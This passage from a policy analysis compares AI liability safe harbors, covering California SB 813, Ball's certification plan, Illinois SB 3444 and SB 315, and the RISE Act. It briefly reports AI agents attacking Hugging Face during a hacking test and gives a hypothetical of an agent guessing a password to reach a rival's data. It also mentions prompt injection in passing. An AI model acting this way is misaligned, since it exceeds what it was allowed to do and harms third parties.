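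Fathom had meanwhile gained about a dozen organizational allies, including the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization; Oakland Privacy, a privacy group; and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance liked that a standing body would write and update the technical standards, which might go out of date if they were written into statute. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight agency, supported the bill because its 2024 report had recommended a central AI council. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, feared that the Governor would control the bill's commission, and McNerney agreed to let each house of the Legislature appoint one member.

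The Chamber's main objection was that a seven-person commission could not know enough to judge standards for AI in hospitals, banks, power plants and laboratories. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice, comment and court review. The committee's staff thought these were fair points and suggested working groups.

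TechNet argued that a California definition of advanced safety would add to a patchwork of state rules. It mentioned a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the July list of supporters and opponents. Both had publicly backed a tougher Illinois bill, SB 315, which would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year. The Illinois legislature had passed it by the end of May.

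Anthropic wanted to go further. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory third-party testing, with power to block a release. The company's accompanying policy framework proposed paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund so that they would not depend on any one developer. A draft federal bill from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would also require large developers to retain licensed IVOs. By the summer of 2026, the two best-known frontier developers were endorsing compulsory audits without a liability shield, which weakens the claim that companies will accept outside scrutiny only in exchange for protection. However, it is easier for a company to endorse a requirement that also binds its competitors than to volunteer alone.

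### The last rewrite

The Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 11 to 2 on July 1, with amendments that included the clause making an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. The bill changed three more times in August, according to the versions on CalMatters's page and the dates on LegiScan.

On August 13 the Assembly deleted the provision that made SB 813 depend on AB 1405. On August 24 McNerney deleted the commission and both levels of standards, and gave a much smaller set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency. The August 24 text also required that an IVO have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. On August 26 a floor amendment removed the word "financial" and stated that an IVO could accept payment from that company at market rates.

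McNerney amended the bill on August 24 while it was before the Assembly Rules Committee, and the Assembly withdrew it from that committee the same day. The last policy committee to hold a hearing on SB 813 had therefore examined a plan for a commission that was never created. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed to it the same day without a dissenting vote. LegiScan gives the Senate's count as 37 in one place and 39 in another. Newsom signed the bill on September 9, and it became chapter 179 of the laws of 2026.

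| Text | Who designates verifiers | Where the safety standard comes from | Value in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney General | Each MRO's own plan | Affirmative defense |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney General | Each MRO's plan, above a state minimum | Rebuttable presumption |
| January 5, 2026 | State AI commission | Each IVO's own plan | None stated |
| July 2, 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency | State AI commission, at two levels | Relevant evidence |
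| September 9, 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Existing standards that the agency identifies | Relevant evidence |

### What the law does now

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation and says it carries out a main recommendation of the Governor's expert panel on AI. But the law is modest, and no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The enacted text, as GovBuddy prints it, does not mention certifying models, and the agency must state on its website that its criteria do not endorse any AI system.

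The agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs and what criteria they must meet. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the measurements and methods behind its assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it and freedom to reach its own conclusions.

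An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report. A developer can still choose its auditor and hire a different one the next year, and the law does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from a single client.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Two grounds from the March 2025 version, outdated methods and serious harm from a model that the IVO approved, are no longer separate reasons for removal. A designation no longer expires after three years unless the agency decides that it should.

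Fathom would have to become a working auditor to benefit, because the law defines an IVO as an AI auditor, a body that conducts audits for others. The law also does not clearly require the agency to designate anyone. Under the March 2025 text, the Attorney General "shall designate one or more MROs", while the law only requires the agency to prepare the criteria and procedures.

The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It then reports their findings to the Legislature. The working groups could be the most important part of the law, because an audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit only if the auditor followed a standard "identified under this chapter". The July draft had referred to standards that the commission published. Under the final text, the agency must publish its requirements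 and criteria for IVOs, but not a list of standards. When it writes those criteria, it must "identify and consider" existing standards, including ones that AI companies developed. A developer could argue that a standard written by its own industry qualifies because the agency considered it. The agency could prevent this dispute by publishing a list of the standards it accepts.

Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, its methods, and any changes in its funding or governance relevant to its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why. The first report is due no sooner than twelve months after the IVO's designation. If the agency takes all the time allowed to write the criteria, legislators will not receive a report before 2029.

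## Which harms and which defendants the protection covers

A legislature that creates a safe harbor has to decide which causes of harm, which kinds of claim, and which defendants it covers. These choices matter as much as the strength of the protection. Full immunity would do little for a developer if it covered only rare accidents, and even a weaker defense might leave a victim with nobody to sue if every defendant could use it.

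### Misuse, malfunction and internal use

An AI model can harm an outsider in several ways. A customer may use it to commit fraud. It may malfunction or do something nobody asked for while a customer is using it properly. Or it may do damage while its developer is testing it or using it internally.

Ball's newsletter plan would have protected certified developers in all of these cases. A reader of Hyperdimensional found this too extreme, arguing that no set of rules could cover every risk and that the threat of paying for bad outcomes makes companies look for the risks the rules miss. In the paper, Ball kept only the protection for user misuse.

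Ball says little about AI systems that malfunction while a customer is using them. Since he applies the protection "only" to misuse, the developer would presumably stay liable if an AI agent deleted another company's files while doing a legitimate task.

Misuse and malfunction can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a customer tells an agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent guesses a password to reach the rival's price list. The customer's instruction was vague, but the agent chose an illegal way to carry it out. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. It proposes using the log of the interaction as the main evidence. Under Ball's plan, a certified developer would have a strong reason to blame the user and would often hold the log.

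Ball is also inconsistent about who can commit misuse. His paper refers in one place to misuse "by others" and in another to "user misuse". His newsletter imagined an attacker who steals the data of hundreds of millions of users through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read and obey. This attacker is not a user in the normal sense, so the first wording would protect the developer and the second might not.

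Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, also separates misuse from malfunction, but to extend developers' liability rather than limit it. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Liability for AI Harms*, he described bills he had helped legislators introduce in New York and Rhode Island. The bills would make even a careful developer liable when its AI did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any business between the developer and the user intended it or could have anticipated it. They leave misuse to existing law.

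### Statutory claims and other defendants

Ball thinks the protection should match what the verifier examines. Under his proposal, verifiers look for risks of bodily injury and property damage, so certification protects a developer from tort suits over those harms. It would not affect claims under civil rights, consumer protection or environmental statutes. If a legislature also wanted verifiers to check for algorithmic bias, he would have it add protection under civil rights law. The principle is sensible, because a certificate about cyberattacks is no evidence that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

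The March 2025 version of SB 813 instead covered claims for personal injury or property damage, apparently even when a statute gave the victim the right to sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought it would stop bereaved families from suing under SB 243, a then-pending bill on companion chatbots. A job applicant rejected by an AI tool because of her race could presumably still have sued, because her loss was neither physical injury nor property damage.

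The March text gave defendants unusually broad protection. Anyone the victim sued could use the defense, even if they had been careless, as long as the system was certified on the day of the injury. That included the developer, the business that deployed the system and the end user. Under this timing rule, a developer that carelessly released a model in January and obtained a certificate in June would, oddly, have had a defense to injuries in July.

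The April amendment limited the protection to developers. The protection still covered many companies that build products on other firms' models, because the bill defined a developer as anyone who develops an AI model or application deployed in California.

Ball deliberately leaves deployers liable because he thinks tort law suits the many businesses that use AI. But a business that deploys a frontier model usually can't retrain it. If a criminal exploits a flaw in the model through that business's app, the business may not have been careless and so may owe nothing. The victim would then have no good claim against the business and no claim against the developer, even though the developer could have fixed the flaw.

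### The platform argument

Ball's case for protecting developers from claims over misuse rests on a comparison with utilities:

1. AI is a platform technology, like electricity, railroads, telecommunications and the internet. Practically all economic, social and scientific activity will come to depend on it.
2. The law gives providers of platform technologies significant or near-total protection when customers misuse them. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime.
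3. The law is right to do this. These technologies have so many uses that a provider liable for all misuse would in effect be paying for the harms of civilization itself, which no firm can do. Statutes and regulation deal with such harms better than lawsuits.
4. AI developers should therefore not pay in tort for their customers' misuse.

Ball adds that the foreseeability requirement limits a railroad's liability, but intelligence plays a part in everything people do, so he finds it hard to say what harms the maker of a human-level AI could not have foreseen. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, then fences it off and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything anyone did with human intelligence, he argues, the "cognition industry" would not last long.

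The parable exaggerates what negligence law demands. The plaintiff must show that the seller failed to take a reasonable precaution, as well as that the harm was foreseeable. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts keep the question of precaution narrow. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. By the same logic, he thinks a developer that had done the standard testing and safety training would probably not be liable if a criminal got around its safeguards and ran a massive internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil considers this a defect in the law and wants strict liability. But if he is right about how courts behave, developers face much less liability than the spring-seller in the parable.

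Ramakrishnan also starts from the fact that general-purpose models can do almost anything, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks negligence suits them because it is general and flexible, and because it accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

The comparison with utilities is weakest on control. A phone company only carries a fraudster's words, whereas an AI model writes them, and its developer can train it to refuse and can watch for suspicious requests. A similar distinction appears in the federal law known as Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, has said that Section 230 will not be a defense when ChatGPT itself creates the content, Reason reports.

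Weil contrasts AI with guns, whose makers have had federal protection since 2005 from suits over crimes committed with their products. Nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already working on safeguards that block harmful uses while allowing others.

Ball accepts much of this. He lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. He also thinks it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with, for instance, 10,000 successful AI-enabled frauds in a day while the developer had little obligation to prevent them. But he wants verifiers rather than juries to make developers take precautions. The platform argument therefore proves less than it first appears to, because the remaining dispute is over who should make developers prevent some misuse, not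 whether they can or should.

Ball has a better reply for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers often can't monitor use, and malicious users can easily remove the safeguards. Because a closed model can always have stronger protections, he expects any liability regime to amount to strict liability for open models. That would follow if courts treated releasing the weights as careless in itself. Weil's account of negligence suggests that they would hesitate to do so, because they rarely ask whether an activity as a whole was worth its risks.

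Ball's argument also depends on following the precedent for utilities rather than the one for manufactured products. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that product liability law requires manufacturers to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and an AI model has something in common with both a manufactured product and a utility.

Lawmakers may also have protected earlier platforms too broadly. Spier and Van Loo, in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, trace the immunity of online platforms to a fear that liability would chill innovation and growth, and to speculation that market pressure would make platforms police bad actors anyway. They want the economic analysis to consider wrongdoers who cannot pay, harm to people outside the platform's network, the money platforms make from user engagement, and new AI tools for monitoring. The pension fund that lost $50 million to a vanished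 gang illustrates the first two problems, because the thieves will never pay and the fund was not the developer's customer.

Ball notes that many of the industries in his comparison are among the most heavily regulated in the country. But that regulation is compulsory, whereas his proposed certification is voluntary. A developer that declined it would face the lawsuits over misuse that he considers a poor way to govern a platform technology. If the platform argument is sound, it supports protecting every developer under compulsory oversight, not just those that choose certification.

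### Five accidents

Specific accidents show the differences in scope most clearly. The table assumes that the developer was careless, that its certificate was valid unless the text below says otherwise, and that no exception for serious fault applies.

| Accident | Ball's newsletter | Ball's paper | SB 813, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Family can sue only the fleet operator | Outside the plan; family can sue both companies | Family can sue neither company |
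| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Tort claim fails | Claim can proceed | Claim fails |
| An armed drone shoots down an airliner by accident | Claim against developer fails | Outside the plan; claim can proceed | Claim fails |
| A developer's agents break into another company during a test | Claim fails | Claim can proceed | Uncertain |
| Criminals use a model to break into another company | Claim fails | Claim fails | Fails if the loss is property damage |

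The Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified AI for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars hit a pedestrian, the March text would have prevented the pedestrian's family from suing either the company or the AI developer, because neither meant to hurt anyone. The April amendment would have restored the family's claim against the company.

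Ball's paper avoids the problem by leaving out self-driving cars, robots and autonomous drones, which he thinks existing law handles reasonably well. This also excludes the armed drone that worried the bill's opponents. But the exclusion will be hard to apply if manufacturers build general-purpose models into machines, because the plan could then cover a model on a laptop but not the same model in a drone.

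The staff also imagined a certified companion chatbot that encourages users to kill themselves. Under Ball's paper, a victim's family could sue, because he is concerned with customers who harm third parties, and here the customer is the victim. A developer might still argue that the user misused the product, for example by lying about their age. A statute based on the paper would need a definition of misuse that rules out this argument.

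In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities (AFP, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, August 2026). Certification under the newsletter plan would have protected OpenAI from a negligence suit by Hugging Face, but certification under Ball's paper would not have, because the paper keeps developers liable for accidents in their own tests. SB 813 is harder to apply because a model that is still being tested may not have a certificate yet, and a court would have to decide whether a break-in counts as property damage.

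After that incident, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argued that harm from advanced AI should carry the same strict liability as blasting with dynamite. The essay also cites an attempt by state-sponsored hackers to compromise American government systems using Anthropic's Claude. Because that was user misuse, Ball's proposal would protect a certified developer in such a case even if its safeguards had been careless. One reason to treat the two kinds of break-in differently is that a developer has far more control over its own tests than over its customers. But the victim's losses may be the same in both, and her right to compensation would depend on who was running the model.

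### Who pays when the developer does not

When a safe harbor defeats a claim, and neither the criminal nor the deployer can be made to pay, the victim bears the loss. SB 813's only penalty for a careless verifier was the loss of its designation. The committee's staff suggested that the only party left to sue might be the Attorney General, for having designated the verifier, but such a suit would be unlikely to succeed because governments are generally immune.

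In the same year, California legislators were trying to close a similar gap with AB 316, which would prevent companies that make or use AI from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI's autonomous actions. A letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), argued that victims would otherwise have no recourse, since AI "doesn't carry liability insurance, doesn't have bank accounts". Under the March version of SB 813, a careless company could have used its certificate as a defense instead of blaming the AI.

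Weil would limit the safe harbor to claims by users. Users can choose a product partly by whether they trust its verifier, and give up their right to sue in exchange, but a pedestrian has no such choice. A self-driving car may have to trade a small risk to its passengers against a larger one to people on the street, and most buyers will prefer the car that favors its passengers. Weil thinks this narrower protection might still attract developers, because most of the liability they worry about involves harm to users. He would consider pairing it with strict liability for developers that do not seek certification, an idea the people behind SB 813 had been somewhat open to.

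This proposal nearly reverses Ball's. In most cases of misuse the victim is a bystander, so Weil's rule would let the pension fund sue but not the chatbot user's family. The rule is fairer to the fund, which never chose the model, but it is hard to defend when the user is a teenager, who is unlikely to have compared verifiers before talking to a chatbot.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy, and Weil likes it because insurers could charge less to developers with better safeguards. But liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. If a safe harbor reduces that to nothing, the insurer owes the victim nothing either. A legislature that wants insurance to compensate victims has to leave developers liable up to some limit and require them to insure up to that limit.

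The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and makes it easier for victims to recover damages below the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI because a cap weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, but he concedes that it makes sense if the aim is compensation.

Ball's optional $500 million threshold would leave the pension fund with nothing, whereas a cap of the same size would let it recover its whole $50 million if it proved negligence. The bank that lost $600 million would do slightly worse under the cap, which would limit its recovery to $500 million. The cap is clearly better for ordinary victims. Neither arrangement would do much after a true disaster. Weil points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance.

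Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sketches a federal compensation fund that would pay victims without requiring them to prove fault. It is based on workers' compensation, under which injured employees receive fixed benefits and give up the right to sue their employer. An agency would decide claims and pay scheduled amounts for financial and other losses, and victims could not bring state tort claims for harms the fund covered. Logue would exclude AI that gives financial or legal advice, for which he prefers to keep existing tort law and the special duties that advisers owe their clients.

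A fund of this kind suits malfunctions better than misuse, because a person hurt by a chatbot or a robot usually knows which product was involved, while a fraud victim often does not. If many thieves use AI for routine tasks such as writing emails, the fund could also end up insuring the public against crime in general. To avoid this, it would have to require proof that the model made a real difference, which brings back one of the hardest questions in a lawsuit. For misuse, capped liability with compulsory insurance looks more workable than a fund. Victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless, though, and developers would get much less protection than Ball wants.

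## What a developer must do to earn protection

The conditions a developer must meet determine what the public gets in exchange for giving up lawsuits. At a minimum, a legislature can require the developer to publish information about its models. Stricter laws can require the developer to declare that it follows a recognized safety framework, earn a certificate from a private verifier, or win the approval of a government agency, with outsiders doing more of the checking at each step.

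### Publishing information

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers mistakes that AI products make while licensed professionals use them to serve clients. Suppose a doctor asks an AI product for a child's dose of a drug, the product gives the adult dose, and the overdose injures the child. Today the parents could try to sue both the doctor and the developer. Under the bill, the developer would be immune if it had published the documents the bill requires.

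The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), asks for three of them:

- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
- a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions given to people who rate its answers;
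- documentation that tells professionals about the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the uses it suits.

The developer must publish the first two before deploying the product. It may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode. If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity for any later harm the delay causes.

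The bill requires a lot of disclosure, but it does not require the product to work well. A developer could qualify by admitting that its product gets one in ten children's doses wrong. The admission would even help the developer shift blame to doctors, because a doctor who ignored the warning would look careless. Developers would therefore have a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and a doctor given fifty warnings may not take much notice of any of them.

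No agency would read the documents, so the first person to check them would probably be the parents' lawyer, after the injury. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the parents could argue that it fell short. The court might then need experts to compare several companies' cards, and the immunity might not end the case early. The comparison also weakens the condition, because a thin card would qualify if the whole industry published thin cards. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, a court can find an entire industry careless.

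The bill sets no penalty for a false model card, but the parents could argue that a false card did not meet the condition. The bill also preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, and withholds immunity for recklessness and willful misconduct. An honest but careless mistake is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the card was still rigorous enough.

The definition of "error" is also odd. It covers false or incomplete output if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the resulting harm, and a product's failure to do what the developer said it could do. The immunity would therefore exclude some mistakes because their harm was unforeseeable. This makes little difference to a negligence claim, which requires foreseeable harm anyway, but it might allow a strict product liability claim.

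Ball's plan would block claims over misuse, whereas Lummis's RISE Act would block claims over malfunctions during proper professional use. The pension fund could still sue under her bill, because the gang that robbed it was not a licensed professional serving a client. Lummis denied that the bill created "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

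The injured child is usually better placed to recover money than the pension fund, since the doctor can be found and probably has malpractice insurance. But the doctor owes money only if he was careless. Medical custom largely defines careful treatment, so a doctor who relied on the product as other competent doctors do might owe nothing, and then nobody would compensate the child.

The bill has no cosponsors and has seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's legislative tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows that it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, six months after Lummis had wanted it to take effect.

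Congress could also require disclosure without offering protection in return. For example, Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years to publish its safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties for violations, which would give it a reason to read what developers published.

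The draft gives developers no new defense in court. Its opening section calls tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to fast-changing AI, which is surprising from someone who proposed a safe harbor from tort claims the same year.

### The Illinois shield for catastrophes

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced as SB 3444 in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These are harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

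A developer qualifies if it publishes a safety and security protocol, follows it until the model is released, and publishes a report on its test results at release. The protocol has to summarize the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, and plans for monitoring the model, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. The developer only has to state in the protocol "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could state that it will use none.

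The duty to follow the protocol ends at release. A developer could promise to watch for customers researching nerve agents, switch off the monitoring a week after launch, and keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. It would not have to publish anything for a new model if it expected no material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also redact trade secrets and security details without the written justification that the RISE Act requires.

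Nobody has to check the protocol or the report before a disaster. Afterward, victims could defeat the protection by proving that the developer had not followed its own protocol, but most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

SB 3444 also reverses Ball's idea of a threshold, because it protects developers only in disasters. If a developer's carelessness led an AI system acting alone to kill 99 people and seriously injure nobody else, the victims' families could sue for negligence. If 100 people died, the families would have to prove recklessness or intent. A developer sued over 90 deaths might therefore try to show that at least 100 people had died.

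Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer would owe nothing, even though the largest developers could pay a $1 billion judgment. No company could pay for a true catastrophe, but that is at most an argument for capping damages.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That goes too far, since the bill does not shield developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct, but it fairly describes what a careless developer would gain after a catastrophe.

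Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Her point about fault depends on courts treating AI development as a highly dangerous activity, which would be new. Plaintiffs could also prove recklessness instead of intent, and a warning from an engineer might be enough to prove it.

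The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill was still there in mid-June.

Five days after that setback, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 to pass SB 315, the audit bill that both companies supported. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reported its enactment in July. The act's annual audits will begin in 2028 at the earliest. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026), written before the governor had acted on the bill.

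Schweikert also mentioned an amendment stating that SB 315 does not give private citizens a right to sue. This protects developers much less than a safe harbor would. Victims cannot sue a developer merely for violating the act, but the amendment does not take away the negligence claims they already had.

### Declaring compliance with a framework

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which the legislature passed in 2025 as HB 149, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A company accused of a violation has a defense if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with the generative AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or with another recognized risk framework. Because following a framework isn't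 enough on its own, companies have a reason to look for violations themselves.

The defense protects a company only from state penalties, not from private lawsuits, because only the state attorney general can enforce the act and injured people cannot sue under it. If the pension fund sued in Texas for negligence, the developer could still cite its compliance with the framework, but only as ordinary evidence of care. The act doesn't require anyone to verify compliance beforehand. The company claims compliance when it needs the defense, and the attorney general can then contest that claim in court.

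SB 3444 would let developers declare compliance in a way that affects private lawsuits. A developer with a protocol much like the one the bill requires would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements that the European Union adopts under Article 56 of its AI Act. That article provides for codes of practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the resulting code in 2025.

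In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) had asked Governor Newsom on OpenAI's behalf for California to accept this kind of compliance as well.

Companies that operate in many places can reasonably object to writing the same document for every government. But SB 3444 requires only that a developer has agreed to the European requirements. If European regulators found that the developer had broken them, the bill would not automatically remove its protection in Illinois.

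Read literally, the European commitment could also excuse a reckless developer. A developer that uses this route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the exception for intentional and reckless harm. A court would probably resist that reading, but victims of a catastrophe should not have to litigate it.

A developer could also comply with SB 3444 by following another state's substantially similar framework. Some developers might therefore receive the Illinois shield for publishing what California's SB 53 already requires.

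### Certification by a private verifier

Under certification, an outside party examines a developer's practices before anyone gets hurt. After SB 813 stalled in 2025, Fathom set out to revive it and promote the idea elsewhere. In October, its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined California bill would change the type of legal protection and that he expected two similar bills in other states soon. In 2026, legislators introduced certification bills in at least four states, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*.

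Connecticut created a pilot program in section 33 of SB 5, a broad AI law that the state enacted on May 27, 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, 2026). HB 5222, a second bill that the legislature passed in May, replaces that section with "substantially similar provisions" (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222*, 2026).

Fathom, which campaigned for the pilot, describes how it works. The state sets safety goals, and its Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five verifiers. The verifiers develop technical criteria and check whether AI models meet the goals. Companies choose whether to take part. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognize other states' verifications.

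Under Connecticut's SB 5, a verified company gets "evidentiary support" if someone sues it. According to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, verification is admissible in private suits over personal injury or property damage, but not in state enforcement actions. This is nearly the reverse of the Texas rule, under which following a framework helps a company against the state but gives it no new protection from injured people.

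Under the Connecticut program, a jury could still find a verified developer careless, so it is hard to see how the program gives industry "the certainty it needs to build responsibly", as Freedman said it does. The public seal may be worth more to a company than the help in court if customers come to trust it.

A false certificate is less dangerous when it gives only weak protection. If a developer hid a failed test from its verifier, the plaintiff could tell the jury about the deception, and the certificate would then hurt the developer. An immunity based on certification needs an explicit rule for deception, such as the exception in Ball's plan, because otherwise the developer might keep its protection until the verifier acted.

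Virginia has so far only ordered a study, without creating a certificate or liability protection. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed SB 384 and HB 797, which direct the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for verifiers. In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the legislation as enacted.

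California, Connecticut and Virginia have not given certified developers a liability shield. Their legislators have been much more willing to encourage outside examination than to limit victims' claims in exchange for it.

State protection also has limited value to a company that sells nationwide, because victims may be able to sue in another state under that state's law. A federal safe harbor could override state claims, as the RISE Act would for professional use. Ball thinks the big developers could unite behind one. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, on the California State Senate's website, he described a federal standard that shields developers from most liability as the industry's "lowest-hanging fruit". The draft Great American AI Act, by contrast, would simply make verification compulsory for large developers.

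### Approval by a government agency

The most demanding condition is that a public agency examine and approve a product. The standard American example is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets sellers of anti-terrorism technology apply to the Department of Homeland Security for limits on their liability.

Connecticut considered a lighter version in an earlier draft of SB 5. According to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), applicants to the draft's safe harbor program would propose guidelines to the Department of Consumer Protection for approval and public comment. Users of AI that followed approved guidelines would gain certain protections under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws, plus a chance to correct violations. The department would not have to approve each AI system. Each program would report every year on its users and on complaints, which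 would give the department some idea of whether the guidelines were working.

SB 3444 offers protection to developers that reach an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models, help it evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The agency does not have to approve anything, so a developer could qualify even if its model did badly in every test. The tests would help victims in one respect, because a developer that released a model after the agency had warned it of a serious danger would have trouble denying that it was reckless.

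The developer must certify to the Illinois attorney general that its agreement meets these terms. A materially false or misleading certification would violate the act, but the bill states no penalty. It also doesn't specify whether a developer that lied would lose its protection. A court would probably conclude, though, that a developer without a qualifying agreement could not use this route.

The table compares these measures with Ball's plan and with SB 813 as enacted.

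| Measure | Condition | Strength | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish a model card and specification; document limitations for professionals | Immunity, except for recklessness or willful misconduct | Errors while licensed professionals serve clients | In Senate committee as of June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and report, or use an accepted substitute | Immunity, except for intentional or reckless harm | Certain disasters with 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Returned to Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
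| Texas HB 149 | Find the violation through internal review while following NIST's or a similar framework | Full defense | State enforcement only | In force since January 2026 |
| Ball's plan | Certification by a licensed verifier | Near immunity, except for serious fault | Tort claims over user misuse | Proposal from 2025 |
| Connecticut pilot | Verification by a state-approved verifier | Evidence | Private suits over injury or property damage | Enacted May 2026 |
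| California SB 813 | Audit under an identified standard | Evidence | Suits alleging harm from AI | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5, earlier draft | Follow guidelines approved by a state agency | Certain protections and a chance to correct violations | State privacy and unfair trade laws | Proposed in an earlier version of the bill |

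## Whether protection from lawsuits would raise spending on safety

Under Ball's plan, developers receive protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety work they would otherwise have skipped. The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 in 2025 similarly told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would give AI companies an incentive to meet state-of-the-art requirements for finding and reducing foreseeable risks.

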